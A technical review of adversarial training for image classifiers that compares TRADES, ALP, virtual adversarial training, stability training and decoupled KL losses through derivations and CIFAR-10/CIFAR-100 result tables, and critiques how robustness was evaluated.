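The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. TRADES, which trains on adversarial examples and pairs outputs by KL divergence, is the reference. PGD and APGD-CE use the cross-entropy loss, and APGD-DLR uses a scaled margin loss.

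| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask and LogitReg | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
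| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask and LogitReg | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |

The first row shows why a margin attack is necessary. The ResNet-18 trained with ConjMask would look far more robust than TRADES if it were tested only with cross-entropy attacks, but APGD-DLR found adversarial examples for nearly every image. Zhang and colleagues interpret the difference as robustness that depends on the attacker's objective. Robust accuracy is defined against attacks with any objective, so the network's is at most 1.28%, and its results under cross-entropy attacks are a clear case of gradient masking.

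Adding LogitReg raised ResNet-18's accuracy under APGD-DLR to 43.29%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to TRADES, at about a third of the training time. But its accuracy under APGD-CE was only 36.92%, and robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest figure in each row. By that measure, TRADES is ahead on all three networks, by 5.4 points on ResNet-18, 17.9 on ViT-Tiny and 6.2 on EfficientNet-B0. LogitReg's accuracy against both attacks together may be lower still, because some images that survive APGD-CE may fail under APGD-DLR.

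The experiments also do not isolate the effect of the logit penalty. Zhang and colleagues introduced it alongside a KL term that pulls the network's output on each masked image towards its output on a blank image of the same average brightness. A blank image contains nothing to classify, so this term may flatten the outputs too. The experiments do not include a network trained with LogitReg alone, so either term could be responsible for the gain under APGD-DLR.

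Zhang and colleagues present the two changes as tests of their theory, not as a finished defence, and say they do not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation. Their tests include a margin attack, which makes them stronger than the early tests of ALP and squeezing. But they use only three gradient attacks, scored separately, with no gradient-free attack and no count of the images classified correctly under all three. ResNet-18's accuracy with LogitReg was almost 26 points lower under APGD-CE than under PGD, even though both attacks maximise the same loss, so there is little reason to think that 36.92% is close to the true robust accuracy.

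## Virtual adversarial training and TRADES: pairing by KL divergence

Before ALP, stability training and virtual adversarial training already penalised the difference between a network's outputs for an image and for an altered copy. Both compared predicted probabilities instead of logits, and neither was designed mainly to resist attackers. TRADES has more in common with these two methods than with ALP.

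### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted networks to treat near-identical pictures alike. In one example, two neighbouring video frames of a fox look the same to a person, but a classifier scored "fox" at 27% on one and 63% on the other. JPEG compression, resizing and cropping caused similar jumps. The team included Goodfellow, who later co-wrote the ALP paper.

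Their method makes a copy $x'$ of each training image by adding Gaussian noise, and minimises

$$L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary training loss, $f$ is the network's output, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\alpha$ is the pairing weight. The noisy copy appears only in the pairing term. Zheng and colleagues had tried using noisy copies as ordinary training examples for an image-ranking network, and its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 with a noise level of 0.2.

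For classifiers, they call $D$ the KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, $p$ for the clean image and $p'$ for the noisy one:

$$-\sum_j p_j \log p'_j = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

The extra term $H(p)$ is the entropy of the clean prediction, which is high when the predicted probabilities are nearly equal. If both predictions are $(0.5, 0.5)$, the KL divergence is zero but the cross-entropy is 0.69. If both are $(0.9, 0.1)$, the KL divergence is still zero but the cross-entropy drops to 0.33. Minimizing the cross-entropy therefore encourages confidence on clean images as well as agreement between the two copies.

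*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) reports ImageNet experiments in which stability training matched or beat data augmentation for specific transformations and gave more robustness to kinds of distortion not seen in training. But random noise rarely moves an image in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Virtual adversarial training

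Virtual adversarial training (VAT) searches for a much more damaging direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. They wanted to improve semi-supervised learning, in which only a few of the training images have labels. Most of the details below come from a longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017).

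An ordinary adversarial attack needs the correct label, because it tries to raise the loss on that label. VAT uses the network's current prediction in place of the label, hence "virtual". It looks for the change $r$ that moves the prediction furthest from its current value:

$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x+r)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel.

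A gradient attack cannot start from the clean image. The divergence is zero at $r = 0$ and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero. Near $r = 0$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives, so the worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues approximate this eigenvector by power iteration, which multiplies a random direction by $H$ and rescales the result to unit length.

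Suppose there are only two pixels, the eigenvalues of $H$ along them are 4 and 1, and the random direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Multiplying by $H$ gives $(2.4, 0.8)$, or $(0.95, 0.32)$ after rescaling. For a change of length 1, this raises the approximate divergence from 1.04 to 1.85, where the maximum is 2. With thousands of pixels, a single iteration could fall further short of the maximum, but Miyato and colleagues found that one was enough for good results.

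They never compute $H$ itself, because the gradient at a point very close to the clean image is nearly proportional to the product they need. One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images, with or without labels, and record the network's prediction for each.
2. Shift each image by a tiny amount ($10^{-6}$) in a random direction, and compute the gradient $g$ of the KL divergence with respect to the shift.
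3. Set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the recorded prediction and the prediction for $x + r_{\text{vadv}}$.
5. Add the average divergence, times a weight $\alpha$, to the usual loss on the labelled images, and update the parameters.

VAT's update treats the recorded prediction as a fixed target, so it moves only the output for the altered image, whereas ALP moves both outputs. With one power iteration, VAT needs three backward passes per update, compared with one for ordinary training.

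To measure what the search contributes, Miyato and colleagues also trained networks with the same penalty but random perturbations, a method close to stability training. The table gives error rates on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Random perturbations | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |

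VAT also helped when every training image had a label. On MNIST, it reduced the test error from 1.11% to 0.64%, slightly below the 0.71% of the best version of adversarial training in the comparison. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, adding a penalty on the entropy of the predictions reduced the semi-supervised error further. The stability-training formula implicitly includes the same entropy term, $H(p)$.

None of these figures measures robustness to attack. While designing ALP, Kannan and colleagues tried VAT on MNIST as a KL-based alternative defence. They report that it improved on their adversarial training baseline but that ALP did consistently better across several settings, including when they reversed the direction of the KL divergence. They give no figures for this comparison.

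### Natural error and boundary error

TRADES, introduced the following year, again used KL divergence. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) derived the method in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* from an analysis of binary classifiers. They are a different team from the one behind *Neural Uncertainty Principle*. A binary classifier here computes a single score $f(x)$ and predicts the class $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Its decision boundary is where the score is zero.

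A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already misclassify the clean image, in which case the attacker need not change anything. Otherwise, it classifies the clean image correctly, but the decision boundary is so close that a permitted change can cross it. These cases don't overlap, so the robust error is exactly

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

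The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that reducing a classifier's error on clean inputs can increase its error under attack. Each input is a single number, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative and those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and is always right on clean inputs. But no input is more than 0.1 from the edge of its strip, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can always change the answer, for instance by moving 0.13 to 0.09. An attacker can't change the answer of a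 classifier that always says "positive", but that classifier is wrong on half of the clean inputs.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strips | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always positive | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The constant classifier is useless, yet no classifier has a lower robust error here. The example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it relies on the unusual assumption that the attacker can change an input's correct label. When the attacker moves 0.13 to 0.09, the correct label changes, and robust error counts the accurate classifier as wrong for predicting the new label. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after a change of 8/255, so any trade-off on real images at that limit needs a different explanation, such as limited training data or networks that cannot represent a better classifier.

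### The upper bound

The number of errors has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the logistic loss $\phi(a) = \log_2(1 + e^{-a})$. The loss $\phi(f(x)y)$ is small when the score $f(x)$ has the correct sign and a large magnitude. They require $\phi$ to be classification-calibrated, which roughly means that minimising it leads to the most accurate classifier.

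Their Theorem 3.1 bounds how far the robust error can exceed $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$, the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E} \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess loss into an upper bound on excess error. In words, the robust error is close to the best possible natural error if the classifier has a low loss on clean inputs and no permitted change to an input can bring its score near zero or reverse its sign.

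The first term on the right bounds the excess natural error, which follows from an earlier result on calibrated losses. The proof that the second term bounds the boundary error has three steps.

1. Count every input within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, whether or not the classifier gets it right. This can only increase the total, and it removes the label from the expression.
2. An input is that close to the boundary when some permitted $X'$ gives $f(X')$ the opposite sign from $f(X)$, so that their product is negative.
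3. The theorem assumes $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and the losses that Zhang and colleagues consider do not fall as their argument becomes more negative. Each sign reversal therefore contributes at least 1 to the term. Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ leaves the sign unchanged, so the bound holds for every such $\lambda$.

With the logistic loss, $\lambda = 1$ and a clean score of 2, an attacked score of $-1$ contributes $\phi(-2) \approx 3.07$. An attacked score of 1 still contributes $\phi(2) \approx 0.18$, even though the attack hasn't changed the predicted class. This is one source of slack in the bound.

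Replacing the two sides of the problem by these smooth terms gives the training objective:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The TRADES objective adds a pairing term to a clean loss, and the attacker maximises the pairing term itself. As in VAT, that term needs no label, and Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images could therefore help train the model.

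Zhang and colleagues say they omit $\psi^{-1}$ from the objective for simplicity, which leaves $\lambda$ to compensate. The omission matters because an excess logistic loss of only 0.01 is compatible with about 12 percentage points of excess natural error.

They also call the bound tight, based on a second theorem and an experiment, but both are weaker evidence than "tight" implies. The theorem's proof uses a classifier that gives every input the same answer. This classifier has no boundary error, and its pairing term can be made almost zero, so the proof does not show how closely the pairing term tracks boundary error when there is some.

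The experiment used a classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from threes, with a perturbation limit of 0.1. The two sides of the inequality differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which Zhang and colleagues call very small. But the robust error was also 0.006 to 0.007, so the bound was about twice the error it was meant to approximate.

### From two classes to KL divergence

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and a single signed score can't represent them. Zhang and colleagues replace $\phi$ with a multi-class loss $\mathcal{L}$, a step they describe as a heuristic:

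$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(X), f(X')\big)/\lambda\Big]$$

In their experiments $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, so the pairing term has the same formula as in stability training. Code and later papers generally use the KL divergence instead. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, write the loss for one image as

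$$\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big) \Big],$$

with $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$. torchattacks, a software library of attacks, likewise describes its version of the TRADES attack as PGD on a KL divergence. The choice makes no difference to the attack, because the two formulas differ only by the entropy of the clean prediction, which the attacker can't change. It does affect the parameter update, since the cross-entropy version also pushes clean predictions towards greater confidence.

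The choice also matters for the theory, because the bound requires the weighted pairing term to be at least 1 whenever the predicted class changes. Suppose the clean prediction is $(0.51, 0.49)$ and the attacked one is $(0.49, 0.51)$. The class changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008, and a pairing weight of 6 raises it to 0.005. A KL pairing term can therefore be tiny while the boundary error is 100%. The cross-entropy between the same predictions is 0.69. In a two-class problem, cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ whenever the predicted classes differ, so any weight above about 1.44 meets the requirement.

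The pairing terms also respond differently to greater confidence. In the two-class theory, the term falls if the attacked score has the same sign as the clean one and a larger magnitude. The KL divergence is lowest when the two predictions are equal, so it penalises a change towards greater confidence in the correct class as well as a harmful one. Moving $\lambda$ from inside the loss to a multiplier outside it also departs from the theorem.

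KL pairing may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Even an objective that matched the theorem would not certify a trained network as robust, because PGD only approximates the maximum and the theorem concerns average errors over the population of inputs, not over a finite training set.

### The algorithm and its settings

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a large network, WRN-34-10, for 100 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. The perturbation limit was 0.031, or about 8/255. Each update has the following steps.

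1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Start each attacked copy at the clean image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that increase the pairing term, projecting the copy back within the limit after each.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the clean images and add $\beta$ times the pairing term.
5. Update the parameters.

The noise in step 2 is necessary because the gradient of the pairing term is zero at the clean image, which is also why VAT uses a tiny random shift. Ten steps can move a pixel by 0.07, enough to cross the whole permitted range. For MNIST, the limit is 0.3, with 40 steps of 0.01.

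Zhang and colleagues used pairing weights of 1 and 6 for their main results. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 26.53% to 44.68% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, clean accuracy varied by about a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

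### Results as published

The next table gives the main CIFAR-10 results under 20 steps of white-box, untargeted PGD, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. "Mixed training" follows Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in using a classification loss on both clean and attacked images, but uses multi-step attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training | 94.64% | 0.15% |
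| Mixed training | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Stability training gave almost no protection, even though it uses the same pairing formula as TRADES. The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the altered copy, so this is good evidence that an attack must choose the copy for pairing to be useful as a defence.

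With a weight of 6, TRADES was 9.6 points more accurate under attack than Mądry and colleagues' network, and 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. With a weight of 1, it was slightly more accurate on both. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own network with the Mądry method, it reached 47.66% accuracy under the same attack, so differences in training code probably explain little of the gap.

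The TRADES evaluation was more thorough than the one in the ALP paper. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, whereas an attack of that length had reduced the released ALP network's accuracy to 0.6%. One-step attacks were weaker than iterative ones, and attacks transferred from another network were weaker than white-box attacks, as expected when gradients are informative. Still, 56.61% was an upper bound on robust accuracy, and later attacks lowered the same network's accuracy to about 53%.

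TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, the black-box contest that had an ALP-trained network among its baselines. The five best untargeted attacks needed image changes 11.41% larger on average to fool the TRADES entry than to fool the runner-up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report on their code page that the contest received 1,995 submissions and that attacks transferred from a TRADES network won the targeted-attack track. Independent attacks are a useful check on a team's own tests, though these attackers had no access to the defences' gradients.

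### How the training recipe differs from ALP's

Both defences attack each image during training and then penalise the difference between the two outputs, but most of the details differ.

| | ALP | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| What the training attack pursues | A classification error | A large pairing term |
| Targeted training attacks | Yes on ImageNet | No |
| Label loss on attacked images | Yes in the paper, no for the released ImageNet network | No |
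| Start of the attack | Random point within the limit | Clean image plus slight noise |
| Pairing distance | Squared, between logits | KL divergence, between probabilities |

When a network is confident and correct on the clean image, the TRADES attack and an attack on the label have nearly the same objective, because the KL divergence is then close to the ordinary cross-entropy. When the network is wrong, the two attacks can move the prediction in opposite directions. Suppose the clean prediction is $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$ and the first class is correct. Changing the prediction to $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ gives a cross-entropy of 2.30 and a KL divergence of 0.05, while changing it to $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ gives 0.51 and 0.37. Of these two changes, the attack on the label would make the first, because it maximizes cross-entropy, and the TRADES attack would make the second, because it maximizes KL divergence.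 The TRADES attack would thus move the image into the correct class. The pairing term would then train the network to keep its wrong answer, and only the loss on the clean image would counteract this.

Like the released ALP network, TRADES is trained without a label loss on attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues found that ALP trained this way had almost no robustness on Tiny ImageNet. TRADES won a contest on the same dataset, so a network can be robust without this loss, at least against black-box attacks. A plausible explanation is that TRADES trains against an approximation of the worst case for its own pairing term, whereas ALP's targeted attack can miss large differences between outputs. However, the two methods also use different distance measures, and the networks and attacks differed.

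Zhang and colleagues discuss ALP in a single paragraph and name two "fundamental differences" between it and TRADES. The first is that the attack raises the classification loss in ALP and the pairing term in TRADES. The second is that ALP's distance between logits has no theoretical guarantee, while TRADES uses a calibrated loss. They repeat the second point on their code page and mark it as important. In the paper's paragraph on ALP, they describe its training attack as untargeted and do not mention the targeted attacks that Kannan and colleagues used on ImageNet.

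The point about the attack also holds for the usual KL version of TRADES. The point about guarantees is weaker, since a change of class can leave both the KL divergence and the distance between logits close to zero. Zhang and colleagues don't support either point with an experiment. They retrained several earlier methods for their CIFAR-10 comparison, including stability training, but not ALP. They also don't report training networks with all four combinations of attack and distance, which would have separated the two differences.

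## Squared error on logits compared with KL divergence on probabilities

Algebra shows much of what the choice of distance does, even without an experiment that separates the distance TRADES uses from its attack. There is less evidence on which distance makes networks more robust, and most of it is indirect.

### Five pairs of outputs

The table gives the squared distance between logits, as in ALP, and the KL divergence between the softmax probabilities, as in TRADES. The probabilities are $p$ for the clean image and $q$ for the attacked one.

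| Clean logits | Attacked logits | Squared distance | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 1) | 8 | 1.06 | 1.61 |
| (5, 2, 1) | (6, 7, 4) | 35 | 1.06 | 1.61 |
| (5, 2, 1) | (5, 1, 2) | 2 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| (20, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 0) | 100 | 0.00009 | 0.0008 |
| (20, 0, 0) | (0, 20, 0) | 800 | 20 | 20 |

The second row adds 3 to every attacked logit in the first. Softmax cancels a constant added to all the logits, so the KL divergence stays the same, while the squared distance more than quadruples. In the third row, the attack swaps the logits of two unlikely classes. The squared distance is a quarter of its value in the first row, but the KL divergence is about a thirty-sixth.

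The two measures disagree most in the fourth row. The network gives the first class a probability above 0.9999 on both images, so the attack barely changed the probabilities. Yet the squared distance is 12.5 times as large as in the first row, where the attack changed the predicted class.

The two distances also respond differently to the scale of the logits. Shrinking all the logits always reduces the squared distance, but if both images already get the same confident answer, enlarging the logits reduces the KL divergence. It is 0.099 for $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$, and multiplying both vectors by ten reduces it to 0.00009, the value in the fourth row. Larger logits increase the KL divergence when the predictions disagree, so they reduce it only where the attack has failed.

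### Two convex functions

Both distances have the same construction. Let

$$A(z) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j},$$

so that $\log p_i = z_i - A(z)$. Write $\tilde z$ for the attacked logits and $d = \tilde z - z$ for the change. Substituting the logarithms into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = A(\tilde z) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i d_i .$$

The gradient of $A$ at $z$ is the probability vector $p$. The right-hand side is therefore the height of $A$ at the attacked logits above the tangent plane drawn at the clean logits. Replacing $A$ by the squared length $\|z\|_2^2$ in the same recipe gives

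$$\|\tilde z\|_2^2 - \|z\|_2^2 - 2 z^\top d = \|d\|_2^2 ,$$

which is ALP's distance. Mathematicians call a gap of this kind a Bregman divergence. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, use the same family to analyse TRADES, but they work with probabilities instead of logits.

The squared length curves equally everywhere and in every direction, so a given change in the logits always produces the same squared error. The function $A$ curves very little where one class dominates, which is why the KL divergence is so small in the fourth row. It doesn't curve at all in the direction that raises all the logits by the same amount, which is why the KL divergence is unchanged in the second row.

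### Small differences

For a small change $d$, the gap depends only on the curvature of $A$ at the clean logits. The matrix of second derivatives of $A$ is the softmax covariance, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big)\, d = \tfrac12 \Big[ \sum_i p_i d_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i d_i\Big)^2 \Big].$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the logit changes when one draws a class at random according to $p$. An equivalent form compares the classes two at a time:

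$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac14 \sum_{j,k} p_j p_k (d_j - d_k)^2 .$$

KL divergence is approximately a weighted sum of squared changes in the gaps between pairs of logits, where the gap between classes $j$ and $k$ has weight $p_j p_k$. With clean logits $(5, 2, 1)$, the weight is 0.044 for the first and second classes, 0.016 for the first and third, and 0.0008 for the second and third. If the first class is correct, a change in the gap between the two wrong classes counts about 1/55 as much as the same change in the gap between the correct class and the more likely wrong class, whereas ALP weights the two changes equally.

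Weighting by probability seems sensible for a defence, because an attacker has to close the gap between the correct class and some other class to cause an error. But the weights come from the current prediction, so if that prediction is wrong, they emphasise the wrong gaps.

The approximation is reasonable only for small changes. If the attack moves the logits a tenth as far as in the first row, from $(5, 2, 1)$ to $(4.8, 2.2, 1)$, the formula gives 0.0038 and the exact value is 0.0043. For the full change, the formula gives 0.38, far below the exact value of 1.06, because the attacked logits lie in a region where $A$ curves more.

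### High temperature

The second link between the distances comes from distillation. Distillation methods commonly divide all logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even, and multiply the loss by $T^2$ so that it does not become negligible.

As $T$ grows, the scaled change $d/T$ becomes small and every probability approaches $1/K$. The small-difference formula then becomes exact in the limit:

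$$\lim_{T \to \infty} T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) = \frac{1}{2K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (d_i - \bar d)^2 ,$$

where $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the softened probabilities and $\bar d$ is the average change over the classes. The sum is the squared distance after subtracting each logit vector's own mean. For the first row of the table it is 8, so the limit is $8/6$, or 1.33. The values on the way are 1.06 at a temperature of 1, 1.43 at 10 and 1.34 at 100.

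Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, prove this limit in a slightly different form. The original analysis of distillation had assumed that the logits of both networks average zero, in which case the limit is simply the squared distance divided by $2K$. Without the assumption, Kim and colleagues find an extra term,

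$$-\frac{1}{2K^2} \Big( \sum_i d_i \Big)^2 ,$$

which is exactly what centring subtracts. For the second row, the squared distance of 35 splits into 8 for the centred part and 27 for the shift, and only the 8 affects the KL limit.

The extra term only cancels the part of the squared distance that would have held the student network's mean logit close to the teacher's. Kim and colleagues describe it as pushing the student's mean away from the teacher's, which is too strong. The combined loss doesn't change when the student's mean moves, so its gradient on the logits neither raises nor lowers their average. The mean can still drift because all the logits depend on shared parameters, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments at high temperatures, the student networks' mean logits did move far from zero.

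At the other extreme, as the temperature approaches zero, the gradient depends only on whether the two networks predict the same class. TRADES normally uses a temperature of 1, which is between matching logits and matching labels.

### The gradient on each side

An update has to move the clean logits, the attacked logits or both. For the squared distance, the gradients are $2(z - \tilde z)$ on the clean side and $-2(z - \tilde z)$ on the attacked side, always equal and opposite. For KL divergence from clean to attacked, they are

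$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial \tilde z_j} = q_j - p_j , \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = p_j \Big[ (z_j - \tilde z_j) - \sum_k p_k (z_k - \tilde z_k) \Big].$$

The first gradient follows from the tangent formula because the gradient of $A(\tilde z)$ is $q$. To get the second, we differentiate the formula with respect to $z_j$. The terms $-p_j$ and $+p_j$ cancel, which leaves only the effect of $z_j$ on the probabilities multiplying $d$. In vector form, this gradient is the softmax covariance times $z - \tilde z$. It is exact for changes of any size, unlike the approximation to the loss.

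The next table evaluates the gradients for three of the pairs. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction to the gradient.

| Pair | Loss | Gradient on clean logits | Gradient on attacked logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 1) | Squared | (4, −4, 0) | (−4, 4, 0) |
| | KL | (0.21, −0.18, −0.03) | (−0.68, 0.66, 0.02) |
| (20, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0) | Squared | (20, 0, 0) | (−20, 0, 0) |
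| | KL | practically 0 | (−0.00009, 0.00005, 0.00005) |
| (20, 0, 0) and (0, 20, 0) | Squared | (40, −40, 0) | (−40, 40, 0) |
| | KL | practically 0 | (−1, 1, 0) |

In the first pair, KL divergence pushes the attacked output towards the clean one more than three times as hard as it pushes the clean output towards the attacked one. When the clean prediction is very confident, as in the third pair, only the attacked output moves. This stops the attacked output from pulling clean predictions towards the attacker's choice. ALP, by contrast, pulls a correct clean prediction down as hard as it pulls the attacked one up.

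In TRADES, this asymmetry depends on the order of the arguments to the KL divergence. Reversing them swaps the two gradient formulas, so the attacked output gets the gradient that can vanish. If the attack has made the network certain of a wrong class, the reversed loss barely corrects the attacked output while strongly pushing the clean output toward that wrong class.

VAT uses only the gradient on the attacked side, while TRADES lets the gradient through both sides.

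### Splitting the KL gradient

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) turns the two gradients into two separate losses. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, extend that work and give a full proof. In the notation used here, with $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$ marking a quantity that the update treats as constant, the decoupled loss is

$$\frac{\alpha}{4} \sum_{j,k} \mathrm{sg}[p_j p_k] \Big( (z_j - z_k) - \mathrm{sg}[\tilde z_j - \tilde z_k] \Big)^2 \;-\; \beta \sum_j \mathrm{sg}[p_j] \log q_j .$$

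The first term is a squared error on differences between logits, and its gradient reaches only the clean logits. The second is a cross-entropy with the clean probabilities as soft labels, and its gradient reaches only the attacked logits. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, these gradients equal those of the KL divergence.

To check the first one, differentiate with respect to $z_j$. Each pair of classes appears twice in the sum, and the square contributes another factor of 2, which together cancel the $\tfrac14$. What remains is

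$$\sum_k p_j p_k \big[ (z_j - z_k) - (\tilde z_j - \tilde z_k) \big],$$

which is the clean-side gradient from before, written out over pairs of classes.

Cui and colleagues call the decoupled loss equivalent to KL divergence, but only the gradients are equal, not the values. For the logits $(5, 2, 1)$ and $(3, 4, 1)$, the decoupled loss is $0.38 + 1.34 = 1.72$, while the KL divergence is 1.06. The difference doesn't affect training, which uses only gradients.

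The split makes it possible to change one part of the KL gradient and leave the other alone. Cui and colleagues make three changes:

- They let the squared error move the attacked logits as well as the clean ones, which they call breaking the asymmetry.
- They replace the weight $p_j p_k$ by its power $(p_j p_k)^{0.4}$, which makes the weights more even.
- They compute the weights from predictions for the class as a whole instead of the single image, so that one badly misclassified image can't supply misleading weights.

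The next table adds these changes one at a time for adversarial training on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

| Pairing loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled form, unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Asymmetry broken | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| Smoother weights added | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| Weights by class | 65.76% | 31.91% |

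The first two rows should be identical because their gradients are the same. They differ by 0.33 points on clean images and 0.09 under attack, a rough measure of the variation between training runs. The gain of 0.22 points from breaking the asymmetry is therefore hard to distinguish from noise. Most of the improvement under attack, 1.28 points, came with the smoother weights. Computing them by class mainly improved clean accuracy. Together, the three changes added 2.9 points on clean images and 1.6 under attack compared with ordinary KL divergence.

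The smoother weights bring the KL loss closer to ALP's. With clean logits $(5, 2, 1)$, the ratio between the largest and smallest weights falls from about 55 to about 5. If the power were 0 instead of 0.4, all the weights would be equal, and the squared-error term would become

$$\frac{\alpha}{4} \sum_{j,k} (d_j - d_k)^2 = \frac{\alpha K}{2} \sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2 ,$$

which is ALP's distance with the mean removed. Once the squared error also moves both outputs, the main remaining differences from ALP are the uneven weights and the soft-label cross-entropy. Cui and colleagues do not draw this comparison, but their best results come from a loss partway between KL pairing and squared error on logits.

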